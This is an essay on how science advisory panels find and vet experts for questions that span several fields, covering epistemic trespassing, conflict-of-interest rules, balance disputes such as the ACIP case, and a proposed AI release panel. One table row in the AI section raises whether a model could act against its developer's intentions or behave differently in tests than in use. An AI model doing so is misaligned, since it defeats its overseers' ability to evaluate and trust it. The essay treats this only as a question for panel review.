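# How science advisory bodies handle questions outside their members' expertise, and what this means for AI safety boards

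## Why advisory bodies face questions their members were not trained in

A science advisory body is a panel of experts that a government, an international organisation or a company appoints to answer questions, while keeping the decision for itself. The panel might judge whether a new drug does more good than harm, or how far the sea will rise by the end of the century. There are four main kinds:

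- A consensus committee is a temporary panel that writes one agreed report on a set question; this is the usual form at the US National Academies, private institutions that advise the American government on science, engineering and medicine.
- A standing government committee stays in place for years and advises a ministry or regulator on whatever comes up in its area, as the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration do.
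- An international assessment brings together scientists from many countries to review the published research on a subject, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- A company board, in the sense meant here, is a panel of experts that advises a firm's managers, for example on the risks of an AI system they want to release.

Advisory bodies get their questions from people who have to make decisions, and those decisions often don't fit within a single academic field. For example, a government may have to choose whether to close schools in an epidemic. A virologist knows how the virus passes from child to child, and an epidemiologist can estimate how much a closure would slow it. Education researchers and economists study what children lose by missing months of lessons. Hardly anyone has done research in all of these subjects, so whoever sits on the panel will be an outsider to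 some part of the question. A question that nobody can answer well without evidence and skills from several fields is a hybrid question.

### Epistemic trespassing

The best-known treatment of this problem is the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), which describes experts in one field who pass judgement on questions in another where they lack competence. Its leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, while makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his public campaign for the vitamin.

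A great chemist like Pauling could go wrong about vitamin C without noticing, because it is a molecule and he knew a great deal about molecules. Whether taking grams of it cures a cold is a question about patients, and answering it requires running clinical trials and knowing how they can mislead.

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much smaller than an academic discipline. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer those questions reliably or responsibly. Expertise in this sense doesn't depend on reputation or on being right. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. He gives the example of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs,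 which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A geologist with a confident answer may be missing the oceanographers' evidence, or may have read it all but lack the skill to weigh it.

Suppose the geologist realises that her question is hybrid. This bears on how she reached her answer, though not directly on whether the answer is true. Ballantyne concludes that she has reason to lower her confidence unless she can offer a defence. He contrasts her with a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. The mechanic can run the quick test and ignore the long one. The geologist cannot reason that way, because recognising the question as hybrid already gives her grounds to doubt that geology alone is enough.

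An expert who answers a question that also falls within another field might defend doing so by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An astronomer can say this about astrology, because astrologers have skills she lacks but no reliable method. The defence works less often between sciences, because experts are quick to dismiss research they don't do themselves, and telling a worthless field from an unfamiliar one takes much of the expertise they lack. If the expert says instead that her own field's evidence settles the matter, she has to explain why the other specialists are still arguing about it.

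Ballantyne expects the most common objection to be that a trained scientist has general reasoning skills that carry over to other subjects. He replies with psychological research on transfer, the use of old learning in new situations. In a 1941 replication of a 1908 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. So skills do transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one, but they transfer poorly when the tasks differ more. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in school. When researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number, though the problem contained no information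 about his age.

Children's arithmetic is very different from a Nobel laureate's judgement, and the study most similar to an advisory panel's work had more encouraging results. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school seniors fragmentary, conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group did better than the students, even though some of the historians had no training in American history. They knew to ask who had written each document and why. This looks like real transfer of skill between neighbouring fields, which advisory panels rely on a good deal.

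Ballantyne attributes trespassers' confidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their grasp of it because they lack the knowledge to spot a bad answer. He calls the idea well confirmed, which is too strong. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, points out that there is a case that the effect is largely a statistical artefact. Test scores and self-ratings are only loosely related, so the lowest scorers will on average rate themselves above their results, and the highest scorers below, even if both groups are equally good at judging themselves. Mars prefers another explanation, that familiar vocabulary and familiar-looking patterns make experts feel as confident outside their field as within it. This fits Pauling's case, but the paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

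The argument does not depend on either mechanism. An expert in a new field has no track record there, so she has had few chances to find out that she is wrong. Ballantyne gives the example of a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without ever having studied jazz, and says we should ask for a demonstration.

He advises the trespasser to acquire the missing expertise or give confident answers only within her own field. She may still investigate questions in other fields and give conditional answers, such as what the chemistry implies if the clinicians establish a particular result. But he suspects that most important questions draw on more than one field, so he suggests that we "never trespass alone". A colleague from the other field can test an answer, and if it sounds right to her, it becomes more reasonable to hold. He compares this arrangement to an easement, the legal right to cross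 somebody else's land.

A committee more or less gives its members permission to consider questions outside their own fields. It also faces a problem that Ballantyne mentions but does not resolve, which is how a chemist can tell whether a physician on the committee is presenting the medical evidence or only one faction's reading of it.

### How much crossing is justified

The philosopher and hospital ethics consultant Jamie Carlin Watson thinks the metaphor of trespass has done some damage, because it makes fields look like fenced property, with every visitor under suspicion. Watson thinks fields overlap, and some lie wholly inside others. The main example is a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) who is in charge of a patient's care and consults an oncologist. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist knows that a transplant requires good nutrition,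 sees that this patient cannot absorb food properly, and rejects the advice. She was right to cross into oncology and overrule a specialist, because she and the oncologist share a body of medical knowledge and she is considering the patient's overall condition. She does not need to claim that oncology is irrelevant, that her own evidence is conclusive, or that her skills make her an oncologist.

Under Watson's rule, an expert has authority in a neighbouring field only to the extent that competence in her own field is also competence in that one. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the definition of brain death, because lawyers help to draft the policies that contain it, but should keep quiet about ventilator settings. Watson accepts that experts from neighbouring fields are of little help when a field is isolated from all others, or when the problem is new to everyone, as the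 spread of the coronavirus was in early 2020.

Watson admits that much of this is compatible with Ballantyne. They differ mainly over whether someone entering another field should be distrusted or welcomed by default. Watson's version is more practical for an advisory body, since a chair can apply it to one question at a time. A dispute over breast screening in Canada shows the difference. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critic's account of the national guidelines, complains that kidney specialists chaired the breast-screening panel in both 2011 and 2018, and that the teams behind the guidelines had no radiologist, breast surgeon, pathologist or oncologist. Such specialists could contribute mainly by filling in an emailed form. The article calls this epistemic trespassing. Under Watson's rule, whether it was trespassing would depend on the question. A kidney specialist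 may be very good at judging whether a trial assigned its patients fairly, because trials in kidney medicine raise the same issue, but a radiologist would know whether the trial's mammograms were good enough to find small tumours.

The kidney specialist may also lack the know-how that comes from long experience in a field. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they argue that outsiders also need a sense of how and to whom to defer, and of when dissent calls for caution. I think an outsider could read the trials, for example, without knowing which ones the specialists stopped trusting years ago.

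In the Noahpinion essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing but leaves out the benefits. Smith cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters all looked for ways to make safety gear more comfortable to wear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders are also freer to contradict a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later came to agree with her. The borders of a field are open to dispute too, because communities of experts mostly certify each other. A group with little real knowledge can therefore occupy a subject and treat every critic as an intruder, which Smith calls squatting.

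The point about borders is sound, and it counts against any panel whose members all come from the field under review. The point about novelty is weaker here. A firm looking for a better harness can collect a hundred strange ideas and keep the one that works, but an advisory body usually gives one answer, which its readers often can't test quickly. The essay's successes were also picked in hindsight, as Smith partly concedes by mentioning the cranks who played down the virus. DiPaolo (2022) argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority over novices. By that standard, a panel has to be more careful than a blogger, since it speaks with official standing to people who asked because they could not judge for themselves.

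### Questioning specialists without being one

If outsiders are useful mainly for the questions they ask, it matters what they need to know to ask good ones. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists without being able to do their work.

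Collins used himself as a test case. He began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent long periods among them. In the mid-2000s he passed an "imitation game", in which judges compare written answers from a real member of a group and from someone posing as one. The organisers had excluded mathematical questions, so he had to discuss the physics but not do calculations. He later sat a more elaborate version with eight technical questions from a Cardiff physicist. Collins reports in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* that his marks compared well with those of the specialists.

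An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, gives a better idea of what someone with interactional expertise could do on a panel. LIGO was the American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the necessary level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on that arrangement. "Of course," said Barish, though he considered such noise a tedious engineering matter rather than a fundamental one. Collins and Evans (2015) include the exchange in *Expertise Revisited I* to show how demanding interactional expertise is. Someone who had only read a clear account of the project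 would probably not have challenged Barish's argument.

They are just as firm about the limits of interactional expertise. Collins had not shown that Barish was wrong, and Barish had to build the detectors and answer for them. They hold that interactional expertise is almost never a sufficient basis for such a technical judgement. They allow it somewhat more influence where public safety is at stake. In an imaginary case where gravitational waves could cause cancer, they would not expect an outsider's remarks to change the physicists' minds about what they had detected, but the remarks might lead the physicists to present their uncertainty differently to the officials who had to act on it.

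For a panel this is a modest and useful role. Collins and Evans think that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible without it, since reviewers constantly judge work they could not do themselves. But interactional expertise comes from time spent in conversation with specialists, and neither reading nor classroom teaching can replace that. One of Collins and Evans's tests for it is whether a person knows, without an explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational wave physics, published a paper that linked his early, disputed detections to bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational wave physicists ignored it, but an outsider searching the literature would have found a respectable-looking paper by a famous physicist. Knowing which papers specialists take seriously is very close to the know-how that Levy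 and Varley find missing in trespassers.

A committee that meets about six times a year cannot give its members this kind of knowledge, so it has to recruit people who already have it. Some people acquire it during their careers. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational wave community, learned to discuss its physics and represented their old field there.

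### Why "is this AI system safe?" is a hybrid question

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Suppose a company asks its advisory board whether a new language model, a system that answers questions and writes programs, is safe to release. Machine-learning researchers can measure what the model does in tests and judge whether the tests brought out its full ability. Biologists can judge whether its answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because they know at which steps beginners fail. Security specialists can try to steal the model or get around its refusals. Understanding how people behave when they use the model requires research on people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and AI ethics, warns that the evidence for making AI systems safe will be "fundamentally incomplete" if the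 field excludes such research. How much risk is acceptable is partly a legal and political question, on which none of these experts has special standing.

The board could divide the question and give each member a piece. Ballantyne doubts that this often works, because the pieces tend to be hybrid too. In the virus example, learning whether the model helps beginners already takes three kinds of training, because somebody has to run an experiment with human participants, assess their laboratory work, and make sure that the model performed as well as it can. The pieces also depend on one another. A dangerous answer matters less if the safeguards reliably block it, and the security specialists have to judge whether they do.

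The members most at risk of trespassing, or making claims outside their expertise, are perhaps those who build AI systems, since they know the machine much as Pauling knew the molecule. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that computer scientists and engineers are not automatically experts in AI safety, and that when they make claims about it they should adjust their confidence in light of safety specialists' assessments. Safety specialists can trespass too, since they may have thought for years about dangerous viruses without ever trying to grow one.

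## Deciding which expertise a question needs and recruiting for it

Somebody has to decide that a question needs both a chemist and a physician before the two can check each other's work on a committee. The US National Academies have a written procedure for deciding which expertise a question needs and filling the seats. They use it often, with about 6,000 experts volunteering for their projects each year, according to their *Principles and practices that guide our work*.

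### From the question to a list of expertise

The procedure begins with the statement of task, the written question that the committee must answer. Staff of the National Academies and members of their standing boards work it out with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, along with the study's length and cost. According to *Our Study Process*, the National Academies' guide for the public, they also use the statement to decide which expertise and perspectives the committee needs. An executive committee of the governing board must approve the statement and often changes it. Occasionally it turns a study down because the question makes little sense as framed or lies outside the Academies' remit. After approval, the sponsor has no control over the study.

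Whoever writes the question largely determines who answers it. If an agency asks how much closing schools would slow an epidemic, the committee needs epidemiologists. If it asks whether to close them, the committee also needs economists and education researchers. The governing board can catch a question that leaves out an important field during its review, but only if a member notices the gap.

The Academies also decline some questions. Under their current principles, they won't take on work where the evidence is too thin, and they try to avoid projects that require value judgements. For example, a committee could estimate how many people would fall ill if schools stayed open and how far children would fall behind if schools closed, but the Academies would presumably not want a sponsor to ask how many illnesses a term of lessons is worth. Many hybrid questions include a value judgement like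 this, which recruiting more experts can't settle.

No formula turns a statement of task into a list of fields. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003, since replaced) gives the example of a study that needs microbiologists, epidemiologists, statisticians and people with broader public-health expertise. Leaving out any one of these could seriously damage the analysis, even if everybody on the committee is eminent. Differences within a discipline can matter as well. A microbiologist who studies soil bacteria might be little help with a respiratory virus, and a list that just has "microbiologist" would hide the problem. Defining a field as a set of questions, as Ballantyne does, would produce a finer list than using university departments.

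Some studies also need what the 2003 policy calls an "industrial" or an "environmental" perspective. The Academies look for someone with relevant experience, for example a person who has worked in a chemical plant and knows which proposals would be practical there. They don't appoint anyone to represent an industry or a campaign. This distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply, because people with such experience often gained it while working for the industry.

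### Finding and vetting the members

Once they have the list, staff ask a wide range of sources for names, often in public. In 2026, for example, the National Academies published a statement of task for a study of early relational health, which concerns young children and their families, and asked for suggestions of experts. Such calls can produce far more names than there are seats. A committee on misinformation about science drew over 350 nominations for 14 places, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science* (2022).

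Staff choose a slate of candidates, several levels of the institution review it, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee. The Academies then publish the members' names and short biographies and open a formal comment period of 20 calendar days. They open another whenever they add members, according to *Provide Comments on a Project*. They use the comments partly to check whether the committee has the expertise its task requires, so it is useful for a commenter to point out, for example, that it has no statistician.

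Somebody from a field the committee lacks can most easily speak up at this step. The staff and the provisional members may not know enough about that field to notice that it is missing. But twenty days is rather short for a specialist to hear of the committee, read its task and look up a dozen or more people.

The provisional members also fill in confidential forms about possible sources of bias and conflicts of interest. They discuss the committee's composition in private at their first meeting and again whenever the membership changes. The National Academies consider the forms, the discussion and the public comments before making the appointments final, and can change the committee until then. They continue to screen members for conflicts throughout the study.

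The Academies treat bias and conflict of interest very differently. In the 2003 policy, bias ordinarily means a view held for intellectual reasons or because of close ties to a group, and it rarely disqualifies anyone. An employee of an aerospace company may sit on a committee about new space missions, and the Academies take her background into account when they choose the other members. But they exclude people so committed to a position that they won't consider evidence against it.

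A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It depends on the member's situation and doesn't imply that she is dishonest. Only current interests count. Under the 2003 policy, a pending job application counted, but the possibility of applying one day did not. The interests of a member's spouse, minor children, employer and business partners counted too. Members could draw on their own published research, but nobody could join a committee whose central purpose was to evaluate her own work or her employer's. She could still give that committee information.

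The Academies brought in new rules in September 2021. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, described several of them in a letter urging the Academies to go further. A financial interest now disqualifies a member if the committee's work could affect it "directly and predictably". Assets worth less than $15,000 don't count, and neither does research money that a funder awards on merit without restrictions on the research or its publication. Members must disclose relevant relationships from the past five years, but those that have ended don't disqualify them. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers the boards that oversee the Academies' programmes, uses the same test and threshold.

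### When a conflicted expert may serve

Sometimes the people who know most about a subject also make money from it. Federal law allows the National Academies to appoint such a person if they determine that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly make it public. According to *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), a conflict counts as unavoidable when a staff member concludes that the Academies cannot find the expertise elsewhere. In 2017 the Academies began printing these disclosures in the reports themselves (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). The Academies' *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018), for instance, has an appendix for them.

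The 2003 policy was stricter for employees of a study's sponsor, who ordinarily could not serve on the committee. The Academies made exceptions for employees with unique scientific or technical expertise who took no part in the sponsor's decisions about the study or its expected results, provided that their presence would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. Scientists at national laboratories often met these conditions, while senior officials did not.

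The weak point is that the Academies themselves decide that nobody else is suitable, and a reader of the report can't see how hard they looked. The claim is more believable for a narrow technical subject than for a broad one. If a study attracts 25 nominations for every seat, as the one on misinformation did, the Academies would need a good explanation for appointing someone with a conflict of interest.

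Goozner and Maudlin wrote their critique for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American health-advocacy group. They investigated 320 people on 21 of the Academies' committees, most of which dealt with health or environmental regulation. They recorded a direct conflict if a member had a financial tie within the past five years to a company or industry relevant to the committee's topic. At least 56 people, or 18 percent, had such a conflict. They classed the records of 66 people as pro-industry, while only nine worked for or had close links with environmental or public-interest groups. About half of the committees had members with an identifiable bias and nobody with a different view to balance them.

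In Schmidt's *Research Issues* (2006), the Academies replied that CSPI's definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. They looked at current financial interests, and if a past tie revealed a distinct bias, they could add someone with the opposing view.

Neither side's case is as strong as it sounds. CSPI did not pick the committees at random, and its definition of a conflict was stricter than the Academies', so the 18 percent is not a rate of rule-breaking. Goozner also acknowledged to Schmidt that the investigation had found no evidence that industry ties distorted a committee's conclusions. But even under that stricter definition, CSPI found no direct conflict in public sources for 264 of the 320 members, so the Academies could evidently fill most seats with qualified people who had no conflicts. The other 56 may have included people with rare skills, and CSPI's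 figures don't show how many of them the Academies could have replaced.

The Academies' screening also depended on what members chose to disclose, because staff did no background checks. In 2003 CSPI and two environmental groups objected to members of a committee on perchlorate, a component of rocket fuel. One of these members, a former government scientist, had consulted for users of the chemical. The Academies kept him on and said that this work had ended. The following year a group representing perchlorate users promoted a new report he had co-written. Defence contractors had commissioned the report, which found trace amounts harmless. The Academies forced him to resign.

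POGO found a larger failure of disclosure in a 2021 Academies report on cancer drugs and other medicines that manufacturers sell in oversized vials, which leads hospitals to throw some away. Congress had asked whether patients were paying for the waste. The Academies had declared unavoidable conflicts for two of the committee's 14 members, but the report did not mention that at least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies. One was a paid expert witness for the drug maker Merck while he served on the committee. The committee advised Congress not to make manufacturers refund the cost of discarded drugs. That may have been good advice, but readers could not take the undisclosed ties into account when they judged it.

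POGO wants the Academies to disqualify anyone with a relevant relationship in the past ten years, unless the Academies publish a reason for an exception. It would also turn away people whose confidentiality agreements prevent them from disclosing such relationships. IAFNS's *How Experts Are Chosen to Inform Public Policy* warns that ever stricter rules may instead keep the most experienced nutrition and food scientists off panels. IAFNS is a research body with food-industry support, so it has a stake in these rules, but its concern is reasonable in fields where companies pay for much of the research.

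A committee can often avoid the problem by hearing a specialist who has a conflict of interest as a witness, which gives it her knowledge without having her help write the conclusions. But she will have left by the time the members start drafting, and they may misread a technical point that she would have corrected. Hearing her as a witness works better if at least one member knows the field well enough to question her closely, as Collins questioned the director of LIGO about power recycling.

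### What counts as balance

Committees that advise American agencies directly come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires a "fairly balanced" membership, judged by both the members' points of view and the committee's work. The Academies stayed outside the Act until January 1997, when a federal appeals court ruled that it applied to them. They protested that agencies and lobbyists would gain influence over their studies, and that December Congress passed a separate section for them. This section also requires balance, but it lets the Academies decide what balance suits the committee's functions.

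The Act doesn't list fields that a committee must cover. Under federal regulations, a committee that needs technical expertise should include people with qualifications and experience relevant to its tasks. In 2020, the federal appeals court in Boston accepted that an agency can balance a committee's membership in many different ways. Courts can still review whether the balance it chose is fair, given the committee's purpose.

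Balance in this sense covers both fields and opinions, and a committee can easily have one without the other. Six toxicologists who disagree strongly about a chemical have a good range of opinion, but perhaps none of them can judge whether a survey of people's exposure to it was sound. Conversely, the members of a committee that covers every relevant discipline may all agree on the policy before they meet. Goozner and Maudlin complained that the Academies mostly took balance to mean a range of professional expertise. They proposed limiting any committee to three members with extensive industry ties, with at least as many public-health-oriented scientists to offset them. This rule would be easy to check, but it sorts scientists into two camps that may have little to do with their disagreements.

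The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fills gaps in expertise one meeting at a time. Most of its advisory committees have a permanent roster, to which the agency adds temporary voting members who know the meeting's topic. If a heart drug seemed to damage the liver, for example, the agency could add a liver specialist for that meeting. This suits a standing committee, which can't foresee every question it will face. But in 2006, Goozner and Maudlin found that the FDA released the full roster only on the day of the meeting or the day before, too late for anyone outside to point out a missing field. The agency also readily granted waivers to people with conflicts of interest, either because it considered the conflict minor or because it needed the expertise. Nearly every panel included members with waivers, and on some they were the majority. In 2005, after a controversy over a panel on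 painkillers, Congress made the agency post the waivers at least 15 days before a meeting.

The British government's code of practice for scientific advisory committees also provides for lay members, who come from outside the committee's specialist fields. A lay member can ask for an explanation that the specialists skipped, or notice when they have moved from estimating a risk to deciding that the public should accept it. Lay members usually can't judge whether the estimate is sound, so they can't substitute for a missing specialist.

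### Disputes over missing expertise

Despite the Academies' own rules, a dispute arose over a committee on research with monkeys and other nonhuman primates. The committee had to examine how far research funded by the National Institutes of Health needs these animals, now and in future. Three of its four specific questions concerned alternatives, such as computer models or tests on cells. Ten of the 13 provisional members had used animals in research. Only three had any expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also used animals. These counts come from *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* by the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns on behalf of animals.

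The Academies flagged two of the three for potential conflicts over their involvement with companies that produce the alternatives. They flagged none of the members who worked with primates, which the institute considered a double standard. The definition of a conflict probably explains much of the difference. A company's profits may depend directly on the answer, while the 2021 rules don't count a public grant won on merit as a conflict. Yet a scientist who has built a career on primate experiments also has a stake in the answer. In a young field where many of the experts work for companies, the rule makes it harder to appoint people who know the new methods than people who know the old ones.

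The institute's point about expertise is stronger than its point about conflicts. Three quarters of the questions were about alternatives, and fewer than a quarter of the members knew anything about them. The committee also needed primate researchers to explain what an alternative would have to replace. But anyone comparing the list of members with the statement of task could have seen the gap.

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) worked from a less clearly defined question. It has no fixed membership, and the government's chief scientific adviser chooses participants for each emergency. In early 2020 SAGE and its subgroups relied mainly on epidemiologists, disease modellers, virologists and behavioural scientists. Ministers received economic advice separately, through the Treasury, so no single panel weighed the harm a lockdown would prevent against its costs. In its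 November 2025 report on political decision-making, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government's failure to state clear objectives had limited how useful the advice could be. The Inquiry recommended open recruitment of experts and representation for the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Open recruitment would give the chief scientific adviser more experts to choose from, but the adviser would still need to know what ministers were trying to achieve before choosing among them.

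In the United States, a similar argument has gone to court. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should receive, and its recommendations affect what insurers cover. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing vaccine critic, removed all 17 members and appointed others, accusing the old committee of persistent conflicts of interest. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

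On 16 March 2026, district judge Brian Murphy ruled that the new committee probably violated the balance requirement. He compared each member with the committee's charter and found that only six of the 15 then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines, "even under the most generous reading" (quoted in Hudson 2026). At least six others appeared to have no relevant expertise or qualifications.

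The government had argued that every member held an advanced degree and that together they had a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields. But according to IFLScience's *RFK Jr's Child Vaccine Policy Changes and Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked*, he answered that non-experts do not represent points of view within the relevant expert community, so a committee of them cannot balance those views. He therefore read a clause about points of view as requiring expertise. That reading is fair because the same clause refers to the committee's functions, and a panel can't perform a technical function without people who understand the subject.

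The charter's requirements were also fairly easy to meet. Any one of four qualifications was enough: knowledge of immunisation and public health, experience using vaccines in practice, experience in vaccine research, or the ability to assess how well vaccines work and how safe they are. A statistician who had never given an injection could have qualified by being good at assessing vaccine trials. She would qualify under Watson's rule for the same reason.

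Murphy also objected to how the replacements were recruited. The committee's own plan calls for a broad appeal for candidates, followed by reference, ethics and conflict-of-interest checks and a detailed review by a steering committee. The whole process usually takes about two years. Recruiting the replacements took a few months, with limited outreach.

The government did not appeal the parts of the ruling that restored the earlier childhood vaccine schedule and set aside the new committee's votes. It appealed only the block on 13 appointees. The *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) argues that the medical groups might have no standing to challenge the appointments and that an appointment might not be a "final agency action", the kind of decision a court can review. Murphy had also asked the parties whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision meant the Act no longer covered the committee.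 According to the *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups answered that the committee is still mainly advisory, since its recommendations don't affect coverage until the CDC's director adopts them.

At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeal judges had doubts about the order blocking the appointees. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorised the court to block them, and that it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address, as Raymond reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government complained that the order had left the committee with too few members to issue recommendations, and that the court might block any new appointees too. The committee had not met since March.

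The court order also did harm. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (November 2026) lists questions about measles, seasonal vaccines and research that nobody at the federal level was resolving. Medical societies had published their own recommendations, but a past president of the American College of Physicians called this a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee. The magazine's publisher is one of the groups that sued, so it had no reason to exaggerate the harm from the order it had sought. Because courts can't quickly replace the unqualified members they block, there is good reason to check qualifications before anyone takes a seat.

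The health department was meanwhile accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. In June 2026 it had issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. Murphy had assessed the appointees against the old charter. If the new one changes the committee's work enough, the government can argue that it needs different members.

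### Splitting up a release decision

Suppose an AI company asks a panel whether it may release a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time. The Academies would probably send the question back, because part of it is a value judgement about acceptable risk. The panel can write its statement of task from the remaining questions, which are factual.

The advisory body then has to decide how to obtain each kind of expertise. A member takes part in the whole discussion and signs the report. A consultant does a defined piece of work, such as running a test, and answers questions about it. A witness presents evidence and leaves. The table shows one way to divide the expertise among these roles.

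| Sub-question | Expertise it needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do when skilled people try to bring out its full ability? | Machine-learning evaluation | A member, with the company's engineers as witnesses |
| Would it help someone to grow a dangerous virus? | Laboratory virology; experiments with human participants | A member for the virology; a consultant to run the experiment |
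| Do its safeguards hold, and could someone steal it? | Computer security | A consultant to attack the system; a member to judge the results |
| Could it act against its developer's intentions, or behave differently in tests than in use? | Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended aims | Two members who disagree about the answer |
| How will people use it, and whom might it hurt? | Social science and psychology | A consultant, with witnesses from the groups affected |
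| Does the law permit release, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Law for the first part; no expertise settles the second | A lawyer as consultant; the company or government decides what is acceptable |

The company's engineers know more about the model than anyone else, but they would be evaluating their own work. The Academies' 2003 policy treated people in that position as witnesses rather than members. The 2025 policy for oversight boards describes another problem with appointing them. Other members may defer too much to a colleague who works for the sponsor, especially a senior one. On a company's own advisory board, the sponsor is also the firm that wants to sell the product.

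An expert in machine-learning evaluation is probably the hardest member to find. Many people with recent experience of frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A rival firm's employee would fail the test for unfair competitive advantage. A former employee who no longer holds shares could join under the Academies' rules, but CSPI would count her as conflicted for five years and POGO would ordinarily exclude her for ten. Large language models are less than ten years old, so POGO's rule would exclude almost everyone who has built one at an affected company, unless the panel published an exception. A former employee whose confidentiality agreement stops her from disclosing relevant ties is a worse candidate than one who can disclose them.

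The panel should include a virologist because it will need that knowledge each time it considers another of the model's answers. The experiment with beginners is easier to give to a consultant, since the panel can specify it in advance. The panel should still agree the design with the consultant before the experiment starts, because a badly chosen comparison group can't be corrected afterwards. If a model's main danger were breaking into computer networks, the panel could replace the virologist with a specialist in that area, much as the FDA adds temporary members to suit the product.

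The panel has two alignment researchers because specialists may disagree about how to interpret the same test. With only one, the other members would have trouble telling a settled finding from one school's opinion. Two can at least show them where the dispute lies, although the second takes up another seat. The social scientist's position is the most debatable. Making her a consultant keeps the panel small, but then nobody with her training is present when the members decide which uses of the model to examine. If the company intends the model for children or people in distress, she should probably be a member.

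The panel needs to keep its consultants available until it finishes the report, because the sub-questions depend on one another. If the security consultant finds a way around the safeguards in the final week, several other answers may need revising. The panel also needs to vet a pool of specialists before the model is ready, since a company is unlikely to hold back a finished product for the two years the vaccine committee normally takes to recruit.

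## A panel without a specialist: the British working party on BSE

In 1988 the British government asked four eminent scientists what a new cattle disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), meant for human health. None of them specialised in the spongiform encephalopathies, the group of diseases to which BSE belongs. BSE, also called mad cow disease, leaves tiny holes in the brain and is always fatal. Vets had identified it in November 1986. It resembled two other diseases in the group, scrapie, which affects sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human illness. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new variant of CJD, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

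Sir Richard Southwood, who chaired the working party, was professor of zoology at Oxford and had mainly studied insects. Anthony Epstein was a virologist and Sir John Walton a neurologist. W. B. Martin, a vet, had directed a research institute for animal diseases near Edinburgh. A minister told Parliament that their task was to advise on the implications of BSE "and matters relevant thereto" (Hansard). The choice of members looks sensible, with a virologist for the infectious agent, a neurologist for the human disease and a vet for the cattle, but the task was too loosely worded for anyone to derive a full list of the fields needed. The panel had no researcher on diseases like BSE, no epidemiologist and nobody who knew what slaughterhouses and food factories did with a carcass.

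The judge Lord Phillips later led a public inquiry into the epidemic with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist. They assessed the working party in *The BSE Inquiry: Findings and Conclusions* (2000), the first of 16 volumes.

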